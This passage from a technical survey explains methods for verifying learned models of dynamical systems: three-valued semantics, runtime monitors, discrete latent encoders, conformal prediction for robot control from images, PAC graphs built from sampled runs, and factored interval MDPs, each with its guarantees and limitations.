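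One remedy is an arrow that leads to a set of cells and guarantees a successor in at least one of them. Gazda and Willemse prove that models with such arrows can describe strictly more collections of systems than models with ordinary must arrows. Onderka and Ratschan avoid must arrows by splitting the system's inputs instead of its states. In the landing-gear example, a single split reveals the fault.

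### Evaluating a formula part by part

A partial model has many completions, which are the fully specified systems that fit it. Under the thorough semantics, a formula is true if it holds in every completion, false if it fails in every completion and unknown otherwise. Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues instead work out the value of each part of the formula and combine the values. For instance, an "or" is true if either side is true, false if both sides are false and undefined otherwise.

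The two approaches can disagree. Suppose q is certainly true at the next step, but the truth of p at the current step is unknown. The formula

(p ∧ ○q) ∨ (¬p ∧ ○q)

holds in every completion, because it means the same as ○q. Evaluated part by part, both sides of the "or" are undefined, and so is the whole. The shorter formula ○q comes out true. With part-by-part evaluation, an analyst can sometimes get a definite verdict just by rewriting the formula.

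The thorough semantics avoids this problem but requires more computation. If a model contains no information, a formula holds in every completion exactly when it is a logical truth, so the thorough check is at least as hard as testing for logical truth.

The verdicts on cells combine the two approaches. The model checker follows each path as a whole, so if the labels are exact, a cell gets a "yes" exactly when the formula holds from every state in the cell, in every system that fits the arrows. It treats undecided labels part by part, so p_A ∨ ¬p_A can fail on a cell that straddles the border of A.

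### Verdicts while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks a single run and gives a verdict after each step. In the three-valued semantics of Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, the verdict is true if every infinite continuation of the run so far would satisfy the formula, false if none would, and unknown otherwise. A true or false verdict never changes as the run continues.

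Like a finite test run, the monitor can refute "always safe" but never confirm it. For "visit A again and again forever", the verdict stays unknown no matter how long the run lasts, because any finite run can be continued in ways that satisfy the property and in ways that violate it.

The usual monitor has no model of the dynamics, so it treats every continuation as possible. In the doubling map x(k+1) = 2x(k) − 3.5, the trajectory from 2.9 goes through 2.3 and 1.1 before it reaches the goal, so for reach-avoid the monitor returns "unknown" three times and then "true". A monitor that also has the graph with cells of width 1 can return "true" one step earlier, because 1.1 is in the yes cell [1, 2). A sound "no" would allow an early warning in the same way. For a formula that depends on history, such as "visit A and visit B", the monitor must look up the current cell together with the automaton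 state.

A monitor's unknown verdict may resolve as the run continues, without any new data or analysis, but an unknown cell stays unknown until the analyst improves the abstraction, even if every run from it so far has succeeded.

### Other guarantees for learned models

Several methods address similar problems to Reed and colleagues' but guarantee something else:

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Undecided cases |
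|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with discrete outputs | The latent model's error is small on average | The system keeps visiting the same states equally often | Have no separate verdict |
| Conformal prediction | A new run stays within predicted limits for T steps, with probability 1 − δ | New prediction errors behave like those in the calibration data | Count as unsafe |
| Graph from sampled trajectories | The graph covers all but a small fraction of new runs | New starting states come from the same distribution | Remain unknown |
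| Factored interval model | A lower bound on the probability of success | Independent noise, known Lipschitz constants | Get a low bound |

### Encoders with discrete outputs

An encoder can be trained to output one of finitely many codes, such as a string of bits, instead of a point in a continuous space. Each code is then a node of the abstraction, so the analyst doesn't need a grid. The latent model gives a probability for each possible next code, which lets a standard probabilistic model checker analyse it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) builds on research of this kind in which the error of the abstraction can be measured.

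The typical guarantee concerns an average. For a deterministic system, let L be the average probability that the latent model gives to wrong next codes, taken over the states the system visits in the long run. Let success after k steps count as γᵏ, for some discount factor γ below 1, and let D be the average difference between the true value of a state and the value that the latent model gives it. If the codes determine the labels exactly, the difference at one state is at most γ times the sum of two terms, the difference at the next state and the probability of a wrong code. Averaging over the visited states gives

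D ≤ γ(D + L), and therefore D ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

The averaging step works only because one more step leaves the long-run distribution of states unchanged.

With L = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.1. This could mean a small error everywhere, or that about a tenth of the visited states are failures that the model shows as successes. The bound doesn't identify those states. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for ordinary LTL, where an event counts equally whenever it happens. Delgrange notes that learning with ordinary LTL objectives is intractable in general and recommends discounted logics, which give later events less weight.

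A change in behaviour can also invalidate the average. Delgrange describes a delivery robot that trains mainly in one corridor of a warehouse and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange criticises current error estimates for assuming a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. He proposes updating the estimates as the robot learns, so that a verifier can mark such a route as uncertified. This would amount to an unknown verdict, but the proposal is not yet a working method.

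### Conformal prediction for control from images

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to bound the error in a new case. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use it in *Pixels to Proofs* to control robots from camera images. Their program plans each movement in the latent space and leaves room for the model's errors, but it doesn't verify an existing controller.

For each latent state and action, a network predicts an ellipsoid that shows in which directions the prediction error is likely to be large. The network may get the size of the ellipsoid wrong, so calibration sets it:

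1. Compute a score for each of n held-out transitions, which measures how large the error was relative to the ellipsoid.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. For a plan of T steps, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up.
4. Scale every ellipsoid to include errors up to this score.

If the new score is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, it exceeds the chosen score with probability at most δ/T. The probability that this happens at any of the T steps is therefore at most δ. The planner then surrounds its trajectory with a tube that allows for errors up to this size, and keeps the tube away from latent states that a classifier marks as unsafe.

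For δ = 0.05 and 40 steps, the calculation needs at least 799 held-out transitions. With fewer, the position in step 3 is greater than n and the ellipsoid is infinite. No finite dataset is enough for an unlimited number of steps, so the method can support "safe for the next 40 steps" but not "always safe".

In 35 trials of a task in which two robot arms move a rope around an obstacle, the method avoided the obstacle in all of them and reached the goal in 31. A planner without safety constraints reached the goal every time but avoided the obstacle in only 19. In a task with a height limit for carrying a cube, the method respected the limit in 33 of 35 trials.

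The weak point is the assumption that errors in calibration and in planned runs are exchangeable. A planner that optimises against a learned model tends to find actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, whereas the calibration data come from randomised runs. Nath and colleagues reduce this mismatch by keeping the tube within the region that the calibration data cover, but this doesn't make the errors exchangeable. Their theorem also relies on a linear approximation of how the state deviates from the plan, and doesn't cover mistakes by the classifier, which is calibrated separately.

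The probability 1 − δ refers to a single new run. With δ = 0.05, up to 50 of 1,000 runs may fail on average, and the failures may all come from the same few starting states. The confidence level of a "yes" in Reed and colleagues' method refers instead to the sampling that located the regions. If that sampling went well and the other premises hold, every run from every state in every yes cell succeeds. If the sampling went badly, the guarantee may be wrong for many runs at once.

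### Graphs built from sampled trajectories

An analyst can also build the graph directly from recorded runs, without a regression. The guarantee is then "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with high confidence, the graph covers all but a small fraction of new runs.

In the simplest version, the analyst draws starting states at random, runs the system for H steps from each, and adds an arrow to the graph for every move that occurs. The analyst then tests the graph on a second, independent set of runs. If none of 299 test runs contains a move missing from the graph, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of new H-step runs contain one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

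This calculation doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, kernel or bound B, and the number of test runs doesn't depend on the dimension, so it would work just as well for the robot with 26 state variables. It also works for whole runs, whereas a test on single random steps can be misleading because the system may spend most of its time in states that the sample rarely includes.

The guarantee covers only runs of H steps from starting states that follow the sampling distribution. The graph can omit rare behaviour, such as the trajectory in the doubling map that starts at 3.5 and never moves. A "yes" therefore means that a typical start will probably succeed for H steps, but it doesn't prove that every state in the cell satisfies the formula. "Unknown" still means that the recorded arrows allow both good and bad paths.

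Nazeri and colleagues mention related methods that bound how far the system's trajectories can drift from the abstraction's. The approximation error accumulates over time, so these bounds can become too loose for long tasks.

### Factored interval models

The method of Nazeri and colleagues handles more dimensions without an encoder by treating each coordinate of the next state separately. It builds an interval MDP. With κ intervals on each of n axes, treating the coordinates separately reduces the number of stored limits by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/n.

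The program calculates the probability limits from recorded transitions. Each transition shows where one state moved under one unknown value of the noise. The Lipschitz constants give a box that contains the points where all other states in the cell would move under the same noise. For each interval on each axis, the program counts the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that touch it. The first count gives the lower limit of the probability and the second gives the upper limit, with a statistical margin. One confidence level, 95% in the experiments, covers all the limits together. The limits therefore describe real noise, separately from confidence in the data.

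On a unicycle with three state variables and 1,000 samples for each cell-action pair, the factored model guaranteed a success probability of 26.8%, compared with 0.09% for the unfactored model. With 25,000 samples per pair, the factored model guaranteed 92.2% and the unfactored model 86.1%. On a robot with four state variables, the factored model guaranteed 86.8%, while the unfactored model ran out of memory.

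The number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension. The four-dimensional robot has 810,000 cells and nine actions, so 25,000 samples per cell-action pair come to about 182 billion transitions, which only a simulator could supply. The independence assumption would also fail for a robot with range readings if its motion had any noise, because a gust that moves the robot changes many readings at once.

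Nazeri and colleagues compute only lower bounds and don't sort the cells into yes, no and unknown. A low bound may mean that the system often fails, or only that there is too little data or the cells are too large.

They also point out that every upper limit on a move's probability is above zero, because a move that was never observed may just be rare. With 25,000 samples and the settings of the four-dimensional robot, the limit for such a move is about 0.001. In the worst case, the move has this probability at every step, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is zero, even for a perfectly safe system. Reed and colleagues can prove "always safe" because their error bound lets them leave a move out of the abstraction, provided the assumptions behind the bound hold.
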